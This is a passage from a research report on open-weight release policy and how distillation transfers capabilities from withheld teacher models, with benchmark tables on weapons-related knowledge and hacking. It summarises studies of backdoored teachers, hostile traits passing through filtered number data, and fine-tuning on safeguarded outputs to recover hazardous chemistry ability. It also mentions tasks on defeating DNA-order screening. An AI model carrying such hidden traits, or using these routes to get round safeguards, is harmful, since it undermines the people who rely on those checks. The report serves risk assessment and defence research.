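- Researchers who don't need the weights can experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that the developer or a university runs.
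- If no form of open access is safe enough, the weights stay closed.

Under this system, a developer might open its largest model and restrict a medium one trained on dangerous biology. It could also move a model to a more open level once it had better safeguards. Özcan and colleagues mention research on making safety training harder to remove and on erasing particular knowledge from a model, but consider these methods immature.

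Sharing weights with vetted researchers risks another leak like Miqu. A sandbox is safer in this respect because the researchers never receive the weights, but it limits what they can study.

The proposal depends on good tests, which are difficult to design. Heim and Koessler explain that proving a model lacks an ability is hard because small changes in a question can produce very different answers. Developers can also choose the tests on which their model looks safest. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to open an advanced model. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the Commission had still not asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for general-purpose models.

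Even if testers fine-tune a model and give it good tools, their results hold only for the methods available at the time. Heim and Koessler suggest setting compute thresholds at about a tenth of the level that current evidence requires, to allow for later improvements in post-training. The same reasoning applies to capability tests for open models. A developer can retest a closed model every few months and restrict it if somebody finds a way to make it more dangerous, but has to leave enough margin before releasing an open one.

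## How small open models are trained from the withheld large one

The second premise of the safety case is that the released models do not acquire dangerous capabilities from the withheld one. Whether it holds depends on what a small student model learns from its large teacher during distillation. Experiments suggest that students learn general reasoning much more easily than obscure facts. There is far less evidence about dangerous knowledge.

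### What a student learns from the runners-up

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the token that came next in a text more likely. If the text reads "She poured the tea into the cup", ordinary training treats "mug" and "violin" as equally wrong guesses for the last word, even though "mug" is a much more sensible one.

A teacher model can supply the missing information. Like any language model, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

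p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and τ is the temperature. Raising τ makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the three words are the whole vocabulary, and the teacher gives them scores of 4, 2 and 0.

| Next word | Teacher's score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| mug | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
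| violin | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

A student trained on these probabilities learns that "cup" is the best answer and that "mug" is a much better one than "violin". At temperature 2, the runners-up get a larger share of the probability, so the student gets a stronger signal about how they compare.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the usual way of combining the two kinds of training. Leaving out a small term that keeps training stable, the student's loss on each token is:

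L = (1 − λ) L_next + λ L_teacher

L_next = −ln q(correct token)

L_teacher = −τ² Σ_i p_i(τ) ln q_i(τ)

The student's probabilities are q and the teacher's are p. The developer chooses λ between 0 (ordinary training) and 1 (training on the teacher alone). The factor τ² compensates for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

Two students can both give "cup" a probability of 0.67, even though student A ranks the other two words correctly and student B reverses them.

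| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of cup, mug and violin | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 |
| L_next | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| L_teacher at temperature 1 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| L_teacher at temperature 2 | 3.57 | 3.88 |

Ordinary training gives the students the same loss, but the teacher's term penalises student B by an extra 0.10 at temperature 1 and 0.31 at temperature 2. Over trillions of tokens, such small corrections teach a student a lot about which words and ideas can replace one another.

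### Text, probabilities and the student's own attempts

The simplest kind of distillation uses only text. The teacher generates answers, and the developer trains the student on them as on any other text. Anyone who can buy access to a closed model can do this, whether or not the terms of service allow it.

Training a small model only on text written by a larger one can transfer a lot of the larger model's ability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by R1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher solved 47.0%.

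Training on the teacher's probabilities gives the student more information per token, but it normally requires access to the teacher's weights, since APIs return few or none of the probabilities. The method is also simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) distils the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 into the 1-billion-parameter version. The teacher has 64 more output slots than the student has vocabulary entries, so the researchers ignored the extra slots and rescaled the teacher's remaining probabilities. They set λ to 0.5 and the temperature to 2.

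A weakness of both methods is that the student practises on text that somebody else wrote. Once it is in use, it has to continue from its own words, including its own mistakes. Developers therefore also use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores every token of it. *VIBE RESEARCH*, a technical blog, gives the reward for each token as:

A = ln p_teacher − ln p_student

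If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it only 0.1, the reward is −1.79, and training makes the student less likely to write that token again. If the teacher would have given it 0.9, the reward is +0.41. The teacher's scores apply to individual tokens, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer, without identifying which of its several thousand tokens made it good or bad.

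The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the student. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes on-policy distillation from several teachers, each specialised in one domain, some of them trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. A developer can use this method to combine several specialists' skills in one model, or could leave out a specialist, such as one trained to find software vulnerabilities. The student might still learn some of that skill from a programming teacher.

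### The developers' recipes

Meta, Google and Alibaba have all distilled open models from larger ones, but their teachers were not all closed.

| Student | Teacher | Were the teacher's weights open? | What the student learned from | Reported gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Behemoth | No | Probabilities | "Substantial", with no figure |
| Gemma 3 | Not named | Not known | Probabilities, then a large teacher in post-training | Not measured separately |
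| Gemma 4 | Gemini 3, for some of the data | No | Text | Not measured separately |
| Smaller Qwen3 models | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B | Yes | Text, then the student's own attempts | 55.0% to 74.4% on a mathematics test, from the second stage |
| Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark | No, though Meta later opened version 1.2 | Probabilities, then the student's own attempts | Not measured separately |

Behemoth, which Meta never released, is the clearest case of a withheld teacher. Meta explained in the Llama 4 announcement that it "codistilled" Maverick, whose weights it did release, from Behemoth, computing most of the teacher's probabilities while Behemoth was still in training. This avoided much of the compute needed to run a model with 288 billion active parameters over trillions of tokens just to produce targets. Meta also designed a loss that changes the balance between the correct token and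 the teacher's probabilities during training, which amounts to varying λ.

Google has used distillation since at least Gemma 2. In an experiment described in the Gemma 2 report, Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens twice, once without a teacher and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher model. The average score on three benchmarks was 60.3 without the teacher and 67.7 with it.

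Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Google trained every size of Gemma 3 with distillation. The vocabulary has about 262,000 entries, but for each token Google kept only 256 of the teacher's probabilities, sampled at random in favour of likelier entries. It set the others to zero and rescaled the ones it kept. This cuts the number of targets about a thousandfold and still gives the student far more information than the single correct token would. In post-training, the student learned from a large teacher that Google had already trained to follow instructions.

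Google doesn't identify either teacher in the report. Farabet has said that Google often distils Gemma from more advanced Gemini models, so a closed teacher is likely, but his remark doesn't establish which one.

Google has confirmed that closed Gemini 3 models generated some of Gemma 4's training data. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes both pre-training and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's. This similarity suggests that Google also distilled Gemma 4 from a teacher's probabilities, but the report never mentions distillation or a teacher.

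Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) calls its recipe for training the smaller models "strong-to-weak distillation". Only the largest open model of each design, the 32-billion-parameter dense model and the 235-billion-parameter mixture of experts, went through all four stages of post-training. Alibaba then used these two as teachers for the smaller models. The students first trained on answers the teachers had written, then wrote their own answers while training moved their token probabilities closer to the teacher's.

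Alibaba tested the second stage on the 8-billion-parameter model by comparing it with reinforcement learning from the same starting point.

| Training of the 8-billion model | 2024 mathematics competition | GPQA Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| On teacher-written answers only | 55.0% | 55.6% | not given |
| With reinforcement learning added | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation added | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

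The student learned more from the teacher than from its own trial and error, and used about a tenth of the computation. Both teachers were open, so this distillation did not transfer anything from a closed model.

Meta trained Muse Glimmer with nearly all of these methods. According to *Meta releases Muse Glimmer* (van Weelie, 2026), Meta used Muse Spark's probabilities throughout pre-training. It then added longer texts with more examples of agents at work and fuller reasoning. In the last stage, it combined supervised fine-tuning, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning.

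Meta published a technical report on Glimmer on 19 October, four days after it opened Muse Spark. LLM Reference's *Muse Glimmer* (2026) notes that the report confirms several of the launch scores, including 51.2 on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, and that these scores came from Meta's internal runs. The model card compares Glimmer with open models of similar size from Google and Alibaba. These comparisons show that Glimmer is competitive, but measuring Muse Spark's contribution would require training a second 30-billion-parameter model on the same data without a teacher.

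Other developers can distil Muse Spark indirectly by training their own models on data that Glimmer generates. Meta lists generating training data for other models among Glimmer's intended uses, and the Apache licence allows it.

### When a student is too small for its teacher

A better teacher can produce a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They set λ to 1 so that the students learned only from the teacher. As the teacher improved, a given student improved at first, then stopped improving, and eventually got worse.

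In these experiments, the strongest teachers' probabilities were harder for the student to match, so it could no longer benefit from their greater skill. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The teacher's size and the length of its training affected the student only through the teacher's own loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time could be as useful, or as difficult to learn from, as a larger one trained more briefly.

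The difficulty small students have in copying the most capable models is a weak safety barrier. When Google DeepMind trained a student with a small teacher and with a large one, the large teacher gave worse results in short training runs but better results in long ones. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 14 trillion tokens, the kind of long run where a large teacher helps. A developer can also use a medium-sized teacher, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-32B.

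Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training, given enough data and computation, can bring a student to as low a loss as distillation can. Distillation is more efficient if the student's training run is not too long for its size and the teacher already exists or will have other uses. If a developer would have to train the teacher for a single student, ordinary training is more efficient.

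A developer that sells access to a closed large model meets that condition, because it has already paid to train the model and can use it as a teacher at little extra cost. The result also limits what closing the model can achieve. If a small model could reach the same level without a teacher, a rival with enough data and computing power could build one without access to the closed model.

Busbridge and colleagues measured how well students predicted web text, not whether they could solve problems, and their largest runs were much shorter than commercial ones. Researchers have also disagreed about whether distillation helps in pre-training. In a 2024 study that Busbridge and colleagues cite, it produced less capable models than ordinary training, but Google, NVIDIA and Apple have all reported gains.

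### Reasoning survives better than rare facts

The Gemma 3 report gives some idea of what abilities a student model retains from a larger one. The next table compares the largest Gemma 3 model with its predecessor and with Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was at the time one of Google's strongest closed models.

| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.6 | 89.0 | 91.8 |
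| HiddenMath (mathematics) | 14.8 | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 34.3 | 42.4 | 64.7 |
| SimpleQA (short questions about facts) | 9.2 | 10.0 | 44.3 |

Gemma 3 nearly matched the closed model at mathematics but answered less than a quarter as many of the factual questions. Its predecessor, which was the same size, was far worse at mathematics and almost equally bad at facts. Better training had greatly improved the model's reasoning but barely changed what it could recall.

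Distillation was only part of the difference, since Google also trained Gemma 3 with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Nobody outside Google knows whether Gemini 2.0 Pro was the teacher. But *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports the same pattern from distillation itself during mid-training, the stage between general pre-training and post-training.

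This is likely because a method for solving equations applies to millions of problems, while a fact about one obscure virus applies to little else. From experiments with invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated in *Physics of Language Models* that a model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The model had to see each fact about 1,000 times in training to reach that level, and with 100 exposures it stored only about half as much.

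By this estimate, a 30-billion-parameter model has room for some 60 billion bits, or 7.5 gigabytes, easily enough to hold the contents of many specialist textbooks. A small general-purpose model forgets rare facts because they appear too seldom in its training data to be stored alongside everything else, not because it lacks room for them. Someone could therefore get it to retain the rare facts of a narrow, dangerous subject by training it on that subject repeatedly.

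The most worrying weapons-related abilities probably depend on both reasoning and knowledge. GPQA Diamond tests a similar mixture in ordinary science, and Gemma 3's score there fell between the extremes, at about two thirds of Gemini 2.0 Pro's. About a year later, the largest Gemma 4 easily passed that Gemini score.

A distilled model's forgetting of rare facts protects people much less against hacking than against the misuse of biology. Much of the information an attacker needs is in the target's code and in public documentation, which the model can read as it works. The model mainly needs programming skill, persistence and the ability to recover from failed attempts, all of which Meta deliberately gave Glimmer.

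### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that deleting everything dangerous from the teacher's text before training the student can fail to stop the transfer.

Researchers instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the word "owl" never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

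Worse traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers took a teacher that had become hostile and deceptive after training on insecure code, and again had it write numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with under 1% for students of normal teachers.

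The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved that if two models begin with the same weights, a small enough training step towards any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, also moves the student towards the teacher in general. Training on the numbers moved the student's nearly identical weights in the direction the teacher's had already moved, and the numbers contained no hidden message that another model could read.

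Maverick and Muse Glimmer have a different number of parameters from their teachers, so they can't have started from the same weights. This kind of hidden transfer is therefore unlikely to be how a large closed model would make a small open one dangerous. It is a greater concern when developers distil between versions of one model, or create the student by cutting parts out of the teacher, as NVIDIA has done with its Minitron models. A student cut from its teacher also keeps some of the teacher's weights and whatever they contain.

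The experiments also dealt mostly with preferences and attitudes. An ability can pass this way too. In a test with a small image classifier, a student learned to recognise handwritten digits with over 50% accuracy after training only on random noise and on outputs unrelated to digits. But recognising ten digits is much simpler than knowing how to grow a pathogen, and nobody appears to have shown hidden transfer of such detailed knowledge.

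### Removing knowledge before distilling

A student trained from scratch seems not to learn knowledge that is entirely absent from its teacher's outputs. The best evidence comes from work on unlearning, or training a finished model to lose a particular ability.

Unlearning usually hides an ability without erasing it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by training a model that had learned unwanted material to imitate one that never had. The two behaved almost identically, but a little fine-tuning quickly restored the first model's ability. The researchers also trained a student with random starting weights on the outputs of a model that had been through unlearning. The student copied its teacher's behaviour, but the ability was much harder to restore by fine-tuning because it had stayed in the teacher's weights.

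This is encouraging for open releases, because users can fine-tune an open model as much as they like. Lee and colleagues also developed a version that takes less computation. It damages a copy of the model with random noise and then repairs it by distillation. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted retraining as well as one built from perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% of the computation.

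But most of these experiments used small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge and skills, such as knowing Korean or being able to multiply. The researchers also tested the method on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge that is not itself secret. The method made unlearning more durable in that test. This result is more relevant, but a model that can answer such questions can't necessarily help with an attack.

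Filtering the training data can also work without a teacher. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a dataset and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models resisted relearning the removed knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and their other abilities did not suffer noticeably. However, they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker could get around much of the protection by supplying the right documents or connecting the model to a search engine.

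Distillation complicates data filtering. Suppose a developer carefully filters the student's texts but uses a teacher trained on unfiltered data. In a harmless article about fermentation, the teacher might give a small probability to a word that belongs in a weapons manual. The filter checks only the article, but the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities, so it could in principle pick up hints that no reader of the data would find. It is unknown whether these hints add up to anything useful. Using a teacher that has itself been through unlearning, as Lee and colleagues did, would avoid the problem.

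Google and Meta both say they filter training data, but neither gives enough detail for outsiders to judge how far this limits the transfer of weapons knowledge. The Gemma 4 team mentions removing personal information and reducing unsafe outputs, a term broad enough to cover both insults and information about nerve agents.

### Hazardous ability from harmless answers

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the second premise in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. They asked closed frontier models questions about harmless chemistry, which the models' safeguards had no reason to block. They then fine-tuned open models on the answers and tested those models on the synthesis and processing of hazardous chemicals.

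The training closed about 40% of the gap between the original open model and an unrestricted frontier model. Stronger teachers and more examples produced bigger gains. A closed model can therefore make an open one more dangerous even if its developer blocks every dangerous request and answer.

It is less clear what the student learned. It may have acquired general chemistry skill that applies to toxic and harmless compounds alike. Or its original training may have already supplied most of the dangerous details, and the teacher's answers taught it to use them in full and careful instructions. If the second explanation is right, the method would work much less well on a student whose developer had filtered its pre-training data, and the result would not conflict with *Deep Ignorance*.

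This experiment also probably understates what a developer's own distillation could transfer. Kaunismaa and colleagues had only the text that a protected API would return, whereas Meta could train Glimmer on Muse Spark's output probabilities throughout Glimmer's pre-training. On the other hand, the researchers chose topics close to the dangerous one, while a developer training a general assistant would use very little data from that area.

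### What Muse Glimmer kept of Muse Spark

Muse Glimmer is the most informative commercial case because Meta rated its teacher model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, then released Glimmer for anyone to download. Meta tested Glimmer's scientific knowledge and laboratory skills and compared it with two open models of about its size and one very large one.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 |
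|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% |
| Biological weapons proxy (WMDP) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| Chemical weapons proxy (WMDP) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

In April, Muse Spark scored 49.7 on what appears to be the same virology test, so Glimmer fell almost 13 points short of its teacher. Glimmer also scored lower than Gemma 4, which had a different teacher. If most of Muse Spark's knowledge of viruses had transferred to Glimmer, it should have stood out among models of its size, but it does not.

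On finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, however, Glimmer came within two points of Kimi K3, which has more than 90 times as many parameters, and beat both models of its own size. This task takes more reasoning than recall, so the result fits the pattern in Gemma 3. Finding such mistakes is also one of the skills behind Muse Spark's high-risk rating.

Glimmer, the student model, answered 86.5% of the questions on the biological weapons proxy correctly, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that it retains much of the relevant background science, even if Meta filtered some biology out of its training.

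One reason Meta gave for rating Glimmer's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower was that it was about as capable as other models of its size and weaker than larger open ones, which made it "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". This argument from marginal risk is reasonable given the table. It means Meta's case for releasing the student rested partly on what rivals had already published, not only on how little the student had learned from its teacher.

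Meta also ran its bottleneck tests on Glimmer, but the model card gives only the resulting rating. Muse Spark's scores on them are public, so if Meta published Glimmer's, outsiders could compare a closed teacher with its open student on the most important tests.

Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings for hacking and loss of control without reporting separate tests. It reasoned that Glimmer is broadly weaker than the first Muse Spark, which it had rated moderate or lower in both areas. The inference is sound if Glimmer is weaker at everything relevant. But a broadly weaker model could still be stronger at some things, and Meta built Glimmer specifically for long tasks with tools. Meta had found the first Muse Spark too weak at such tasks to be a serious hacker.

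Meta also concluded that Glimmer was not "frontier AI" under its framework, because it is less capable than Muse Spark, and assessed it only "as a matter of prudence". The framework's demanding rules for open weights, such as training the model in the dangerous subject before testing it, therefore did not formally apply. A small student model can be exempt from the strictest tests because its teacher is more capable, even though the teacher is the reason to suspect the student might have learned something dangerous.

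### The missing comparison

To measure how much dangerous capability an open model gains from a closed one, a developer would have to train the same open model twice, once with the closed model as its teacher and once without, then fine-tune both for harm and test them. No developer appears to have published this comparison for biological weapons or hacking. Without it, a high score could come from the closed model or from the internet, which contains most of the same science.

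Researchers already run comparisons of this kind on less sensitive questions. *Inherited or Learned?* uses teachers with a backdoor, so that a particular trigger in the prompt makes them produce a chosen output. It compares students distilled from a teacher's probabilities, students trained only on a teacher's text, and students trained without a teacher. The researchers checked that each teacher produced the chosen output at least 99% of the time with the trigger and almost never without it, so a faulty teacher could not explain a student's failure to respond.

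The check was worth making because, in an earlier run, the software had failed to recognise some of the teacher's saved weights and replaced them with random numbers without warning. The researchers discarded that run before analysing it. A developer that made the same mistake in a safety test might conclude that nothing dangerous passes from teacher to student, only because the error had removed whatever the teacher could have passed on.

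Comparing students trained with and without the teacher helps in judging the decision to keep the teacher closed. If students trained without it are just as dangerous, then distillation is not why closing the teacher failed, and filtering the teacher's outputs would not have helped. A developer deciding whether to release a student does not need this comparison, because it only needs to know what the student can do, not where the ability came from.

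## Dangerous capability measured across sizes of one family

Keeping the largest model closed can only help if it has dangerous capabilities that the released sizes lack. The most direct way to check is to run the same tests on several sizes of one family. Researchers have done this for weapons-related knowledge and hacking, and to a lesser extent for persuasion and self-replication. Scores on tests of dangerous knowledge usually rise with model size, but gradually. For hacking and persuasion, a model's generation, its post-training and the way people use it often matter at least as much as its size.

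### What a comparison within one family can show

Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Small 24B differ in developer, training data and year as well as size, so nobody can attribute a difference in their scores to size alone. Models in the same family share roughly the same data and methods, so size is the main difference between them.

Size is rarely the only difference between models in a family. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 5.6 times as many total parameters as the smaller one but only 1.4 times as many active ones, and it took almost ten times as many GPU-hours to train. Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models by distillation from the larger ones, so post-training also differed across that family. Outsiders can test only the sizes they can get, so if the developer never offers the largest model to anyone, they have to guess its abilities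 from the trend among the smaller ones.

Scores can change with size in three ways:

- They can grow steadily, with each doubling of the parameters adding about the same amount.
- They can jump, staying low up to one tier and rising sharply at the next.
- They can depend very little on size, in which case closing the largest model withholds almost nothing.

The boundary between the largest model and the next largest is a natural place to draw a safety line only if dangerous capability jumps between them. Steady growth can still justify closing the largest model, but the developer then needs another basis for deciding how much capability is too much, and that limit has to fall between the two models.

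Distinguishing a jump in capability from steady growth requires scores from at least three model sizes, because two scores are consistent with either. Many families have dangerous-capability scores for only two sizes. The gaps between sizes are also uneven. Llama 3 goes from 8 billion parameters to 70 billion in one step, which is more than three doublings, so even steady growth produces a large difference between those two models.

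### Knowledge about biological weapons

The clearest case of dangerous capability growing steadily with model size comes from WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) ran it on Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They counted the letter each model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal could not lower the score. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. They found a similar pattern on the chemistry and hacking questions, and in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

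The five Llama models come from three releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), so Meta's methods changed a little between sizes, but the trend is still smooth. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives biology scores for two sizes in each of two Qwen generations, and the gains per doubling in size are similar.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain per doubling of size |
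|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 billion: about 55% | 405 billion: about 85% | about 3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion: 73.5% | 32 billion: 80.7% | about 3.3 points |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion: 78.6% | 32 billion: 83.4% | 2.4 points |

At 3.5 points per doubling in size, going from Llama's 3-billion-parameter model to its 8-billion model would add about 5 points, and going from 8 billion to 70 billion would add about 11. A bar chart of those scores would appear to show a jump at 70 billion, but only because that step covers more doublings.

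Human experts scored 60.5% on the same test, and all four Qwen models scored higher. If knowing more than an expert were enough to make a model dangerous, the threshold would be below 7 billion parameters, and hardly anyone proposes withholding models that small.

WMDP also seems to be a fair guide to more sensitive knowledge. Its creators removed 122 biology questions that were too hazardous to publish. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reports that two models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, each scored about the same on those questions as on the public ones. This supports WMDP as a test of what a model knows, but it does not show whether the model can help someone use that knowledge.

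### OpenAI tested only the larger gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of a harmfully fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did not include the smaller gpt-oss-20b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) say they focused on the 120b because it was more capable. That is sensible if the only question is whether to release both models, since the smaller one is probably safe if the larger one is, but it doesn't show how much danger the extra parameters added.

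The study compares a maliciously trained gpt-oss-120b with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The gpt-oss model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. The two were about equal on average on tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. In simulated attacks on computer networks, neither completed any scenario without hints.

Like gpt-oss, o3 was below OpenAI's "high" threshold, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI was already treating another closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached that threshold. So in August 2025, OpenAI was withholding the weights of models on both sides of the threshold.

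OpenAI did not publish dangerous capability tests for gpt-oss-20b, but it published ordinary benchmarks for both sizes. These results are with the models set to reason at length.

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 mathematics competition, with tools | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 60.7% | 62.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 71.5% | 80.1% |
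| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 10.8% | 30.0% |
| SimpleQA (short questions about facts, no browsing) | 6.7% | 16.8% |

The small model does as well as the large one at mathematics and nearly as well at programming, but it recalls far fewer facts. Distillation had a similar effect on Gemma 3. If danger follows the same pattern, size should matter more for weapons that depend on obscure knowledge than for hacking. Access to tools narrows the gap in some cases. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the larger model led by 4.0 points without tools and 1.7 with them.

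Wallace and colleagues write that even small open models could reach the "high" level if progress continues at a similar pace.

### Thirteen open models on the same biology tests

In November 2026 Reflection AI released Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters, and compared it with twelve other open models. These ranged in size from Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, to Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, and included Qwen3.8-Max. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on four SecureBio tests. On three of them, a model got a question right only if it selected every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones.

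| Test | Human expert reference | Beam | Kimi K3 | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced biology problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology laboratory work | 21.1% | 52.0% | 50.5% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 31% | 61.0% | 60.0% | 61.0% (Beam) |

Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, the two largest models of known size, came first and second on the two general biology tests. On the two tests closest to weapons work, Kimi K3 was no better than Beam, which has less than a fifth as many parameters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from DeepSeek's smaller tier, tied with Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max on the pathogen test. The weakest of the thirteen models scored 48.3% on that test, well above the expert reference.

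These models come from many developers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Good biology data may raise a small model's score, and filtered data may lower a large model's. The results are still relevant to a developer that wants to withhold a model because of its size, since all thirteen scores on the pathogen test fall within 13 points of one another and people can already download all the models.

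Reflection also tested multi-step biological design work with tools. In one task, the models planned how to divide a long DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could order and join. Eleven of the thirteen models solved each of the ten examples at least once in three attempts. Scores differed more on a second task, on defeating the screening that DNA suppliers use. Kimi K3 led with an average of 46.2%, against 27.9% for Beam. Beam reached 51.6% when Reflection counted only its best attempt at each example, so the larger model led partly because it was more reliable.

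### Hacking

Meta's tests of Llama 3 in 2024 are an early example of size having no consistent effect. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that larger sizes wrote more insecure code than smaller ones, though their code was closer to the reference solutions. Insecure code endangers the people who use it, but writing it doesn't indicate skill at attacking. In simulated phishing, where one model tried to deceive another, the 70-billion-parameter model succeeded in 24% of attempts and the 405-billion-parameter model in 14%. The comparison is weak because the 70-billion-parameter model also played the victim and judged the results. Meta published its tests as *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) so others could run them.

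Security knowledge grows with model size, much as biological knowledge does. *CyberCertBench* (2026) tested open models on material from professional security certifications and found that accuracy correlated strongly with parameter count. But there were big exceptions across families. Qwen3 14B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B were nearly as accurate as Llama 3.1 405B.

Finding flaws in real software is closer to what an attacker does. For *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) collected 95 real vulnerabilities that their employer, the security company AISLE, had found with AI. They gave ten inexpensive models the relevant source files and asked them to find the flaws again. Each model had four attempts per flaw and got credit only if it identified the same code, cause, attack condition and effect.

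With a short briefing on the software, gpt-oss-120b found 52 of the 95 flaws and gpt-oss-20b found 40. Without the briefing, the larger model found 48 and the smaller one again found 40. Each model's result has a statistical uncertainty of about ten percentage points either way, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Two closed OpenAI models from the same generation, GPT-5.4 nano and the larger GPT-5.4 mini, found at most 47 and 58 flaws, respectively.

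These differences are large enough to matter to an attacker, but the number of attempts matters about as much. Going from one attempt to four added between 12 and 20 flaws per model. On average, a single attempt found 68% as many flaws as four attempts did. If that average holds for gpt-oss-120b, one attempt with it would find about 35 flaws, fewer than the 40 that the much smaller gpt-oss model found in four. Across families, a larger model doesn't always find more flaws either, since Mistral Small 4, with 119 billion parameters, found 38.

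The test was easier than real hacking in one way, because the researchers told each model which files to examine. They also counted only the known flaws each model found and did not check how many of its other reports were false alarms.

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, tested the next step, producing an input that crashes the vulnerable program. They gave each model a program's source code and a description of a flaw, then let it submit any number of inputs within two hours. Qwen3.5 was the only generation they tested at four sizes. Each model tried each of ten tasks three times.

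| Qwen3.5 model | Successes on six easier tasks (18 runs) | Successes on four harder tasks (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 14 | 0 |
| 9 billion | 12 | 0 |
| 27 billion | 17 | 1 |
| 35 billion, of which 3 billion active | 13 | 1 |

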